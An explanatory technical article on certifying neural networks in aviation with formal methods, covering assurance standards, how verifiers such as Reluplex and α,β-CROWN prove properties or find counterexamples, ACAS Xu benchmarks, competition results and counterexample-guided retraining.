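# Testing and hardening neural networks with formal methods: failing inputs, retraining and evidence for certification

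## What counts as evidence for safety-critical software, and why do neural networks need a different kind?

Safety-critical software can injure or kill people if it fails. Examples include the code that moves an aircraft's control surfaces or applies a train's brakes. Before an airline can carry passengers with such software on board, an aviation authority has to approve it based on evidence from the developer. Engineers have spent decades working out what this evidence should be for conventional programs, which people write line by line. A neural network instead learns its behaviour from example data, and much of the established evidence is either impossible to produce for a network or uninformative.

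Formal methods, which use logic and mathematics to give rigorous guarantees about software, could fill part of the gap. A test shows what a program did on one input, while a proof covers every input in a set. Aircraft makers already use formal methods on conventional code. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes one tool they use, Astrée, which checks programs of up to a few million lines for faults such as arithmetic errors and invalid memory accesses. Research on applying formal methods to neural networks is much newer.

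### How aviation software earns approval

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves systems in Europe, and the Federal Aviation Administration does so in the United States. The amount of evidence each requires depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be. As Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) explain in *ML meets aerospace*, safety engineers first list the ways in which a function can fail. They rank each failure by its effect, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", and set a limit on its probability per flight hour. They also use the ranking to assign a design assurance level, from E (lowest) to A (highest), with more evidence required at each higher level.

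Their case study shows that the same technology can fall under very different levels. A small neural network identifies a device connected to an aircraft's computer by its electrical signature. In the trial, the devices were coloured LEDs. Mistaking one colour for another has no safety effect, but driving some other device as if it were a lamp could start a fire, which the team ranks as catastrophic. The same recognition system would fall under level D for cabin lighting and level A for emergency lighting.

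Under DO-178C, the standard for the software itself, engineers write high-level requirements for what the software must do, refine them into low-level requirements precise enough to code from, and then write the code. They record the links in both directions, so that a reviewer can trace any requirement to the code that fulfils it and any piece of code to the requirement that justifies it. Tests must then show that the software satisfies each requirement. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, an article in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, adds that engineers examine how the software handles invalid inputs, degraded sensor data and equipment failures.

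A requirement might be "when the aircraft is below 1,000 feet and the landing gear is up, sound a warning". The code will contain a condition with two parts and a line that sounds the warning. The tester derives the tests from the requirement, without looking at the code. The tests cover an aircraft that is low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up. The requirement determines the correct result of each test in advance.

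Structural coverage comes in after that. The tester measures which parts of the code the requirement-based tests ran, and DO-178C grades the measure by assurance level:

- At level C the tests must run every statement. In the example the first test is enough.
- At level B every decision must also come out both true and false, so the tester needs one case with the warning and one without.
- At level A the tests must also show that each part of a condition can change the outcome by itself. Engineers call this modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, and here it takes all three tests.

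Code that no test reached needs an explanation. Perhaps the tester forgot a case, or the requirements are incomplete, or the code does something that nobody asked for. Coverage measures how thorough the tests were and exposes behaviour that no requirement calls for, but it does not show that the code is correct.

Urban and Miné report that verification already accounts for more than half the cost of developing avionics software. This is one reason the industry welcomed DO-333, a supplement to the standard that lets developers do part of the verification by formal proof.

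### Where the pattern breaks

A neural network, in the form that most verification research treats, is a function made of weighted sums and a very simple non-linear step. Each unit in a layer takes the outputs x₁ to xₙ of the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results together with a constant, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The unit then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which may number in the thousands or many millions, until the outputs on example data are close to the desired ones.

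The program that evaluates such a function is a short loop of multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero. The same loop can run a network that recognises runways and one that gives advice on collisions. An engineer can trace the loop to a requirement, but the behaviour depends on the weights, and nobody chose any single weight or can trace it to a requirement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development, and counts DO-178 among the standards that do not suffice for it. Luettig and colleagues point out that the existing process assumes people designed the system, and did so with good intentions.

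Structural coverage fares even worse than tracing. Consider a toy network with one input, two ReLU units and the output

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) − 3·ReLU(x − 3).

Suppose the output must never be negative for any x between 0 and 8. A tester tries x = 4, gets 2·3 − 3·1 = 3, and records a pass. That one test runs every arithmetic operation in the program and leaves hardly any code uncovered. Yet at x = 8 the output is 14 − 15 = −1. The failures start just past x = 7, and no feature of the code indicates that boundary.

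*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test activates, as a replacement. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats it as the counterpart of statement coverage. Neuron coverage turned out to be a weak measure. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, and notes that further tests still find misbehaviour after coverage is complete. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding in its title. Researchers have since devised finer measures, several of which are reviewed in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), including a version of MC/DC.

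The toy network shows why this kind of repair is hard. The single test x = 4 activates both units, so neuron coverage is already complete. A stricter criterion could require tests for every possible combination of active and inactive units, of which there can be up to 2ⁿ for n units. Even that would not guarantee finding the failure, because x = 4 and x = 8 activate exactly the same units, yet one passes and the other fails.

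### Properties, counterexamples and the network they concern

Formal verification examines the function directly instead of measuring which code the tests ran. The engineer states a *property*, a mathematical requirement that the output satisfy a given condition for every input in a given set, such as "f(x) ≥ 0 for all x from 0 to 8". A *counterexample* is an input in the set for which the output breaks the condition. A *verifier* is a tool that tries to prove the property or find a counterexample, and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". For the toy network, the correct result is "violated" on the range from 0 to 8, because x = 8 is a counterexample, and "holds" on the range from 0 to 7.

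A more serious case is ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that advises pilots how to manoeuvre when another aircraft threatens to come too close. It relies on precalculated data that, as Werner and colleagues explain, current certified avionics hardware can hardly store. Researchers have therefore used neural networks to reproduce the data in less memory. The reproduction is inexact, so a network's advice can differ from the advice based on the original data.

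A simple property for a network of this kind might be that it must not advise the pilot that they are clear of conflict when the other aircraft is straight ahead, less than a kilometre away and closing. To make this precise, the engineer sets a range for each input, such as the distance, the bearing and the two speeds, and expresses the requirement as a comparison between the scores the network assigns to each possible advisory. The property covers every situation within those ranges, whereas a tester could sample a million of them and miss the one that fails.

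Someone still has to decide which inputs matter, and EASA's scheme starts from the *operational design domain* (ODD), the operating conditions under which the learned component is meant to work. The developer describes the ODD through parameters, their ranges and distributions, and the dependencies between them, since the permissible range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. For a component that reads camera images, the parameters can include brightness, contrast and the blur that vibration causes. EASA keeps the ODD separate from the operational domain of the whole system, which is usually less detailed. Carmakers, as Werner and colleagues note, use "ODD" for the conditions of the whole system.

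A property also concerns one version of the network. EASA calls the network as it leaves training the *trained model*, and the version converted to run on the target computer the *inference model*. Conversion can change the arithmetic, for instance by storing the weights with fewer digits, so a proof about the trained model does not necessarily hold for the inference model. Similarly, Urban and Miné point out that in conventional software, a result about source code does not count for the compiled program unless the developer has also certified the compilation.

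### Learning assurance

EASA set out its replacement for the broken part of the chain in a concept paper on machine learning. The trade outlet AIN (2024) reported in March 2024 that the paper's second issue had just been released. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Its central idea is *learning assurance*, planned and systematic work to give adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements, perform well on new data, and stay reliable under adverse conditions.

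The paper offered a first set of objectives, which were not legally binding. For supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, EASA said it would initially accept no learned components at the two highest design assurance levels for aircraft, A and B. A newer version, released in June 2026 according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, also covers advanced automation and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

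The steps of learning assurance form what EASA calls a W-shaped process, which *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*, in Aviation Week, traces to a joint project of the agency and the company Daedalean. Conventional development follows a V, from requirements down to code and back up through tests, and the W joins two Vs. In the first, engineers write the requirements, define the ODD, collect and prepare the data, train the model and verify the result. In the second, they convert the trained model into the inference model, verify that version and check it against the requirements. They use a training set to establish the model's behaviour, a separate validation set to tune settings such as the number of layers, and a separate test set to assess first the trained model and later the inference model. Two sets count as independent only if they share no data and have a certain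 level of statistical independence, though EASA expects to relax this for less critical applications. A counterexample that an engineer adds to the training set can therefore no longer serve as independent test evidence.

Engineers can use formal methods at two stages of this process. During development, a verifier can search for failing inputs, which help engineers find what is wrong with the network and retrain or repair it. During verification, it can try to prove that no failing input remains in a stated region. Testing a finite number of samples cannot prove this when the region is continuous. Both uses are possible with the toy network. The counterexample x = 8 shows that the second unit lowers the output too much. If the engineer changes that unit's weight from −3 to −2, the output stays at 4 for every x above 3, and a few lines of algebra prove that it is never negative. The change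 also raises the output at x = 4 from 3 to 4, although the original output there was not a failure.

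## How does a verification tool find a failing input or prove that none exists?

A few lines of algebra were enough for the toy network, which had one input and two units. A verifier automates comparable work for networks with hundreds or millions of units. It first negates the property to get a query: is there an x in the input set for which f(x) breaks the condition?

Many tools print "satisfiable" or "SAT" when they find such an x, called a counterexample, and "unsatisfiable" or "UNSAT" when they prove that none exists. This can confuse newcomers, because "satisfiable" sounds like a pass but means that the network violates the property.

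### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the requirement is y ≤ 1.5. The approach that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which uses the ranges of the inputs to bound each value in the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. h₂ has the same range, so y is at most 2. This bound doesn't prove the requirement, but it isn't evidence of a failure either, because there may be no input for which y reaches 2. In fact, h₁ reaches 1 only at (1, 0) and h₂ only at (1, 1), so they can't both be 1 for the same input. Interval arithmetic misses this because it doesn't keep track of the fact that both units depend on the same inputs.

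A better approach uses the shape of the ReLU, which either passes its value on unchanged ("on") or returns zero ("off"). With the state of both units fixed, y is a plain linear expression:

| h₁ | h₂ | Region of the square | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| on | off | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| off | on | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
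| off | off | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 |

The four regions cover the whole square and y never exceeds 1, so the property holds. Finding the largest value of a linear expression over a region with straight edges is a *linear program*. Computers solve linear programs quickly even with thousands of variables, so the difficulty lies in the number of cases.

If the requirement is tightened to y ≤ 0.98, the table already contains a counterexample, because the output at (1, 0) is 1. The failing inputs form a thin strip along the edge x₁ = 1 and cover about 1% of the square. A tester who draws 100 points uniformly at random misses all of them with a probability of about 0.36. Drawing around 450 points brings that probability below 0.01 and still takes little compute. With a requirement of y ≤ 0.9998, the strip would cover only about 0.01% of the square, and 100 random tests would miss it with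 a probability of about 0.99, while the four-case analysis would take the same amount of work as before.

### Handing the query to a solver

General-purpose solvers can do the case analysis if someone writes the network in their input language. A solver for *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) combines a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for arithmetic. The engineer writes each ReLU as "if z ≥ 0 then h = z, otherwise h = 0". The solver picks a state for one unit, checks whether the resulting linear constraints contradict each other, picks a state for the next, and backtracks when it finds a contradiction. If every combination leads to a contradiction, no counterexample exists.

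*Mixed-integer programming* expresses the same choice in numbers. Each unit gets an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ M·a, h ≤ z + M·(1 − a)

Here M is a constant at least as large as the maximum of |z|, so M = 1 is enough in the example. With a = 1 the inequalities force h = z, and with a = 0 they force h = 0. An optimiser can then search for the largest y directly.

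Both encodings can lead to 2ⁿ cases for n units. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried four SMT solvers and the commercial optimiser Gurobi on eight easy queries about networks with 300 ReLUs, with a four-hour limit per query. Two of the SMT solvers answered none, and the other two answered two each. Gurobi answered three within a second or so and ran out of time on the other five. According to its logs, it was fast as long as it did not have to split cases.

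Their own solver, Reluplex, solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear programs, and delays splitting as long as possible. It represents each ReLU with two variables, z for the input and h for the output, and temporarily allows values that violate h = max(0, z).

In the two-input network, suppose the query is for an input where y ≥ 0.99, which would violate y ≤ 0.98. The search can start at x₁ = x₂ = 0, where y = 0 is too low. The solver sets y to 0.99 and raises h₁ to 0.99 to keep y = h₁ + h₂ true. But z₁ is still 0, which violates h₁ = ReLU(z₁). To fix this, the solver sets z₁ to 0.99 and raises x₁ to 0.99 to keep z₁ = x₁ − x₂ true. Every equation now holds, with z₂ at −0.01 and h₂ at 0, so the solver has found the counterexample (0.99, 0) without splitting.

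When the repairs keep undoing each other, Reluplex splits. Katz and colleagues set the threshold at five repairs of the same unit. After each split, the solver recomputes the ranges of the other variables. Often a unit's range no longer includes zero, which fixes its state without another split. In their experiments, splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. The solver also traces contradictions to the splits that caused them. If the fifth nested split caused a conflict that appears after the eighth, the solver can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth together.

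### Why no tool is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is *NP-complete* for ReLU networks. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterexample, but finding one is, in the worst case, as hard as many other problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

The proof shows how to disguise a classic logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause is true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. For a clause with the three values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expression

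1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 if at least one value is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. A "not" is simply 1 − q. A network can compute this expression for each of n clauses and add up the results, and the sum can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A few more ReLUs rule out inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. Anyone with a verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

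A network with 300 ReLUs has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off combinations. The theorem concerns the worst case, though, and real networks are often much easier to verify. The 2025 round of the main competition for verification tools even included 100 disguised puzzles, with up to 100 letters each, and three tools solved them all.

### Bounds first, splits where the bounds fail

Most leading verifiers now start from the cheap end, with bounds, and improve on plain intervals by keeping track of how values depend on the inputs. For a unit whose z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

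ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This replacement of a bent function by straight lines is a *linear relaxation*. In the example l = −1 and u = 1 for both units, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2. In the sum, x₂ cancels:

y ≤ x₁ + ½ ≤ 1.5

The relaxation proves y ≤ 1.5 without any splits, whereas plain intervals proved only y ≤ 2. In a deeper network, the tool computes a range for each unit layer by layer, replaces each undecided ReLU with lines above and below it, and substitutes backwards until the bound depends only on the inputs. Most of this work is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly. The tool can also adjust the slope of the lower line to tighten the final bound.

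If the requirement is y ≤ 1.2, a bound of 1.5 is not good enough. The point where the relaxed bound reaches 1.5 is no counterexample either, because x₁ = 1 gives a true output of 1. So the tool splits the problem and bounds each part again, a scheme called *branch and bound*:

1. With h₁ off, y equals h₂, which is at most 1. This branch is finished, and h₂ never needs a split.
2. With h₁ on, the relaxation of h₂ gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which still reaches 1.5. The tool splits h₂.
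3. With both on, y = 2x₁ − 1 ≤ 1. With only h₁ on, y = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1. Both branches are finished.

That makes three final cases instead of four, a trivial reduction here, but in a large network one early bound can remove the need to check an enormous number of combinations. A tool can also split the input range. Splitting the range of x₁ at 0.5 and 0.75 gives upper bounds of about 0.67, 0.9 and 1.2 on the three pieces, which is again a proof. This works well for a handful of inputs but badly for the thousands of pixels in an image.

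A verifier is *sound* if it never answers "holds" when the property is false. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Interval arithmetic and linear relaxation are sound but incomplete. Branch and bound on the ReLUs is sound and also complete, because the bounds are exact once every unit's state is fixed.

"Unknown" can therefore mean that an incomplete method produced a bound that was too loose, as with y ≤ 2, or that a complete method ran out of time or memory. Neither is evidence for or against the property. An engineer who gets "unknown" can allow more time, try another tool, or divide the input set into smaller pieces and see which ones the tool still cannot decide.

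### Why tools look for a failure before attempting a proof

One failing input settles a query, so it makes sense to search for one for a few seconds before starting the slower work of a proof, which has to cover every case. The search can sample inputs at random, but a *gradient attack* is usually better. It starts at some input, computes the direction in which the output moves fastest towards a violation, takes a step that way and repeats, without leaving the input set.

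At (0.6, 0.3) in the example, y is 0.3 and rises fastest when x₁ increases and x₂ decreases. Changing each input by 0.1 per step, the attack moves through (0.7, 0.2), (0.8, 0.1) and (0.9, 0) to (1, 0), where y = 1 violates the requirement y ≤ 0.98. It finds a failing input in four steps, while a set of 100 random tests misses one a third of the time. But from (0.2, 0.6) the attack cannot move, because both units are off and the gradient is zero. The same is true for a quarter of the square, so attacks restart from many points.

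A tool that only searches for failing inputs, by sampling or optimisation, is a *falsifier*. Its counterexamples are as valid as any other tool's, because a single run of the network confirms each one, but failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists.

| Method | If it finds a failing input | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests | The property is violated | Failures are probably rare among inputs drawn in the same way |
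| Gradient attack | The property is violated | No conclusion |
| Sound, incomplete verifier | Usually left to an attack | "Holds" if the bound is tight enough, otherwise "unknown" |
| Sound, complete verifier | The property is violated | "Holds", or "unknown" if time runs out |

One advantage of random tests over attacks is that their results have a statistical meaning. If 3% of the square failed, 100 uniform tests would all pass less than 5% of the time, so 100 passes are fair evidence that failures cover less than 3% of the square. They are weak evidence about how often the network will fail in operation if some inputs arrive more often than others.

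Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on a falsifier that competed with the verifiers. SobolBox spreads sample points evenly over the input set, refines the most extreme ones by optimisation and, if it still sees no violation, answers that the property holds. Its developer labels that answer "high-confidence but unsound". When the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences in checking counterexamples, 437 of its answers in the main track were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The next worst tool had 20. (Verifiers make mistakes too, for instance through rounding.)

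The competition also has 50 queries with planted counterexamples that are hard for gradient attacks to find. The verifier α,β-CROWN found all 50, but its own team designed the test.

### What engineers ask verifiers to prove

The simplest kind of property is an *output range*, such as y ≤ 1.5. A counterexample is one input whose output falls outside the range. Engineers often phrase such requirements as "if the inputs lie in these ranges, the output must lie in that one". For a network that chooses between options, the property compares the options' scores instead of limiting one number.

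*Monotonicity* means that the output must not fall when a certain input rises (or must not rise, depending on the application). Showing a violation requires comparing the outputs at two points, so the counterexample is a pair. In the two-input network, y never falls as x₁ grows, but it can fall as x₂ grows. For example, it falls from 0.9 at (0.9, 0) to 0.8 at (0.9, 0.1). The verifier can search for such a pair by treating two copies of the network as one larger network.

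*Local robustness* means that the output stays the same, or nearly so, for all inputs within a small distance of one given input. For a network that picks a label, Katz and colleagues require every x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most δ to get the same label as x. A counterexample is a slightly altered input with a different label, called an *adversarial example* in machine learning. Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one point. Katz and colleagues also describe a global version, in which any two inputs within δ of each other must produce similar outputs. Checking it requires two copies of the network and can't be limited to a small region, and in 2017 they could prove it only for small networks.

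Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, contributed robustness, monotonicity and range queries to the competition. Its networks use sensor readings over time to estimate how much longer a mechanical aircraft component will last. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the robustness queries change 2 to 16 input values by 5 to 40%, and the monotonicity queries shift inputs by 5 to 20% from a recorded case. The range queries check whether the estimated remaining life is plausible for given ranges of readings.

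A verifier can also check that a network has no *backdoor trigger*. Someone who tampers with the training data can teach a network to give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears, such as a small sticker on a road sign. The property to prove might be that no pattern in a four-by-four-pixel patch makes the network classify every image in a given set as "speed limit 80". A counterexample is a single pattern that works on all the images, so the verifier needs a copy of the network for each image, with the patch pixels shared between the copies. A proof rules out triggers of that size and position on those images, and a slightly larger sticker would need a new proof.

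### ACAS Xu, the standard example

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, and it gives advice on turning left or right. The original table of advice takes up more than 2 GB, while the 45 neural networks that reproduce it take up less than 3 MB in total. Katz and colleagues chose these early prototypes as their test case, and nearly every verifier since has been tested on them.

Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which it appears, its heading relative to one's own, and the two speeds. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of nine times until the aircraft lose their vertical separation and five previous advisories. Each has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total and outputs five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per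 second and a strong one 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the *lowest* score.

Earlier developers had tested the collision avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. To cover the inputs in between, the team wrote ten properties. The third is a precise form of the requirement that a network must not give the all-clear when the other aircraft is straight ahead and closing. It covers all inputs for which

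- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet,
- the intruder appears within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead,
- its heading is at least 3.10 radians from one's own, so that it is flying almost exactly the opposite way,
- one's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960.

For all of these, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

| | Requirement | Networks | Result in 2017 |
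|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved |
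| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | refuted |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved |
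| 10 | Intruder far away, in a different network from property 6: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved |

In total, Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 queries, refuted 36 and ran out of time on 5. Property 4 took about five minutes per network on average, while the single proof of property 6 took 50 hours. Property 7 timed out. It covers nearly every distance, direction and speed that the network can accept as input, and the researchers attributed the timeout to this large input set and to the particular network.

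The researchers decided that the networks' behaviour in the property 2 counterexamples was acceptable, which meant that the requirement was too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so if that advisory was a turn, "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. For property 8, however, the counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. The team had already seen hints of this discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network.

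They also tested local robustness around five arbitrary points of one network, with five values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1. Three were robust at every δ, and the other two only up to some value between 0.025 and 0.05. At one of the robust points, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. Larger neighbourhoods leave more units undecided, so there are more cases to check.

The properties concern single advisories, so these results do not show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues identified linking advisories to safe flight as future work.

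ACAS Xu is now largely solved as a challenge for verifiers. The 2025 competition used a slightly larger set of 186 queries, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools answered them all, finding that the property holds in 139 and is violated in 47. The engineering software company MathWorks has included the exercise as a worked example for customers since its 2026 software release, under the title *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

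### How large a network can the tools handle?

Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Since 2020, developers have compared their verifiers every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, held in Lisbon. As in earlier years, the organisers ran all the tools on rented cloud computers, with standard file formats and the developers' chosen settings.

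In the 2025 round, seven tools completed the evaluation on 16 sets of queries in the regular track and 9 in an extended one. A query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing. Kaulen and colleagues ranked α,β-CROWN first, with correct answers to 2,575 of the 2,699 regular queries, or 95%. A team led from the University of Illinois develops this tool, which combines linear relaxations on a graphics processor with branch and bound. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, came second with 90%. It learns from contradictions, as SMT solvers do. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA List, came third.

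Two features of the competition flatter that 95%. Two-fifths of the regular queries concern two very small networks that classify sentences. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, 30 of which reach the small network, and the proofs cover only the small network. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed or co-proposed four of the 16 regular sets. On the other hand, it made several of its sets harder by removing queries that a simple bound could prove. A selection of the sets gives a better idea of the range:

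| Task | Parameters in the network | Input values | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
| Image classification, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
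| Image classification, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
| Image classification with VGG-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |

A network's parameter count does not reliably show how hard it is to verify. The result on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because some of its 18 queries change only a single pixel. Most units cannot switch between on and off under such a small change. The vision transformers have two thousand times fewer parameters, but α,β-CROWN still failed on more than a third of their queries. Transformers contain more complicated functions than the ReLU, and all 3,072 input values may change at once, though by no more than 1/255 of their full range.

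Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. A set called Relusplitter contains older queries, including some on ACAS Xu, with each network rewritten so that every output stays the same but more units can be either on or off. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of these queries, and PyRAT, the next best, solved 35%.

A tool earns as many points for a counterexample as for a proof, so a solved query can mean that the network violates the property. In the traffic sign recognition set, which uses networks with weights reduced to +1 and −1, α,β-CROWN solved 43 of 45 queries, all by finding counterexamples.

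## How is a network retrained or repaired with the failing inputs, and does it work?

To repair a network, the developer has to turn a counterexample, which is a single input, into a change to thousands of weights. It helps to check first whether the network or the requirement is at fault. When Katz and colleagues looked at how ACAS Xu failed their second property, they decided that the requirement was too strict, so retraining would only have taught the networks to meet a bad requirement.

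If the network is at fault, the usual remedy is a *retraining loop*:

1. Run a verifier on the property, and stop if it answers "holds".
2. Work out what the network should have returned for the counterexample.
3. Add the corrected example to the training data. Alternatively, add a penalty to the loss (the error measure that training minimises) that grows with the size of the violation.
4. Train the network further and go back to step 1.

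Researchers also call this counterexample-guided repair or, after an older technique for generating programs, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). If the verifier returns "unknown", the developer has neither a proof nor a new counterexample for retraining, so the loop suits networks for which the verifier can usually find one or the other.

### Fixing one corner, then the next

The two-input network from the previous section has the hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Let the output be

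y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂

with both weights starting at 1, and let the requirement be y ≤ 0.98. The verifier returns the counterexample (1, 0), where y = 1. Suppose that retraining lowers w₁ to 0.9. The output at (1, 0) drops to 0.9, but the verifier now returns (1, 1), where h₁ is 0, h₂ is 1 and y is still 1. A second round lowers w₂ to 0.9 as well, and this time the verifier answers "holds". The proof is short. As the previous section showed, h₁ + h₂ is never more than 1, so with positive weights y can never exceed the larger weight, which is 0.9.

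The failing inputs covered about 1% of the square, but the repair lowers every non-zero output by 10%, including those that were correct. At (0.6, 0.3), for instance, the output falls from 0.3 to 0.27. Setting both weights to 0.98 would have fixed the failures and lowered these outputs by only 2%, but nothing in ordinary training makes it stop at the smallest sufficient change.

Retraining can also cause new failures. h₁ and h₂ have the same average over the square, so an optimiser that lowers w₁ to 0.9 can keep the average output unchanged by raising w₂ to 1.1. That fixes (1, 0) but makes (1, 1) worse, with an output of 1.1. The verifier therefore has to recheck the whole property after each round, and every other property the network satisfied before.

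### Who supplies the correct output?

A verifier returns a failing input without a label. If the network imitates an existing table, as ACAS Xu does, the developer can look up the correct output in the table, but most networks have no such reference.

Retraining for local robustness usually gives the altered input the same label as the original. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) point out that this works badly near the border between two classes. Suppose a network is 51% sure that a badly written digit is a 7. A slight change to the image that lowers this to 49% flips the label and counts as a violation, although the output has hardly changed. A slight change that raises it to 91% is not a violation, because the label stays the same, even though the output has changed far more. Casadio and colleagues recommend limiting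 how far the scores may move instead.

The property itself can also supply the answer. Muraro (2025), in *Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods*, a master's thesis from the University of Padua, looks for the smallest change to the output scores that satisfies the property. If y₁ to yₘ are the scores at the counterexample, the task is to choose corrections s₁ to sₘ that

minimise s₁² + … + sₘ², so that the scores y₁ + s₁, …, yₘ + sₘ satisfy the property.

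Each network in the thesis selects the output with the highest score. Suppose the property requires "strong right", but the network gives "weak right" 0.6 and "strong right" 0.5, with all other scores far lower. The smallest correction changes both scores to 0.55, a tie that just satisfies the property. Keeping the new scores close to the old ones disturbs the rest of the network as little as possible.

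This works best when the property specifies the correct output. A property that only forbids "clear of conflict" doesn't specify which way to turn, so the smallest correction favours whichever turn already had the second-best score. The property doesn't guarantee that this turn is the safe one.

One new example among tens of thousands has little influence on training, so developers usually add variants. For each counterexample, Muraro adds ten examples with the same input and scores that differ only by random amounts of up to 0.05. This mainly gives that one point more weight. Varying the input as well would teach the network about the surrounding region, but each nearby input would need its own correct output. Muraro verifies multiple properties separately, so each round can yield one counterexample per violated property.

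### Does the loop have to end?

After two rounds the toy network was finished. Larger networks offer no such assurance, and Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, worked out what can and cannot be guaranteed. They write repair as an optimisation problem:

minimise J(θ), subject to s(f_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in the input set.

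θ stands for all the weights, and s is a function that is negative exactly when the output breaks the property. For the toy network, s would be 0.98 − y. J measures what the repair should preserve, and can be the training loss or the distance between the new and old weights.

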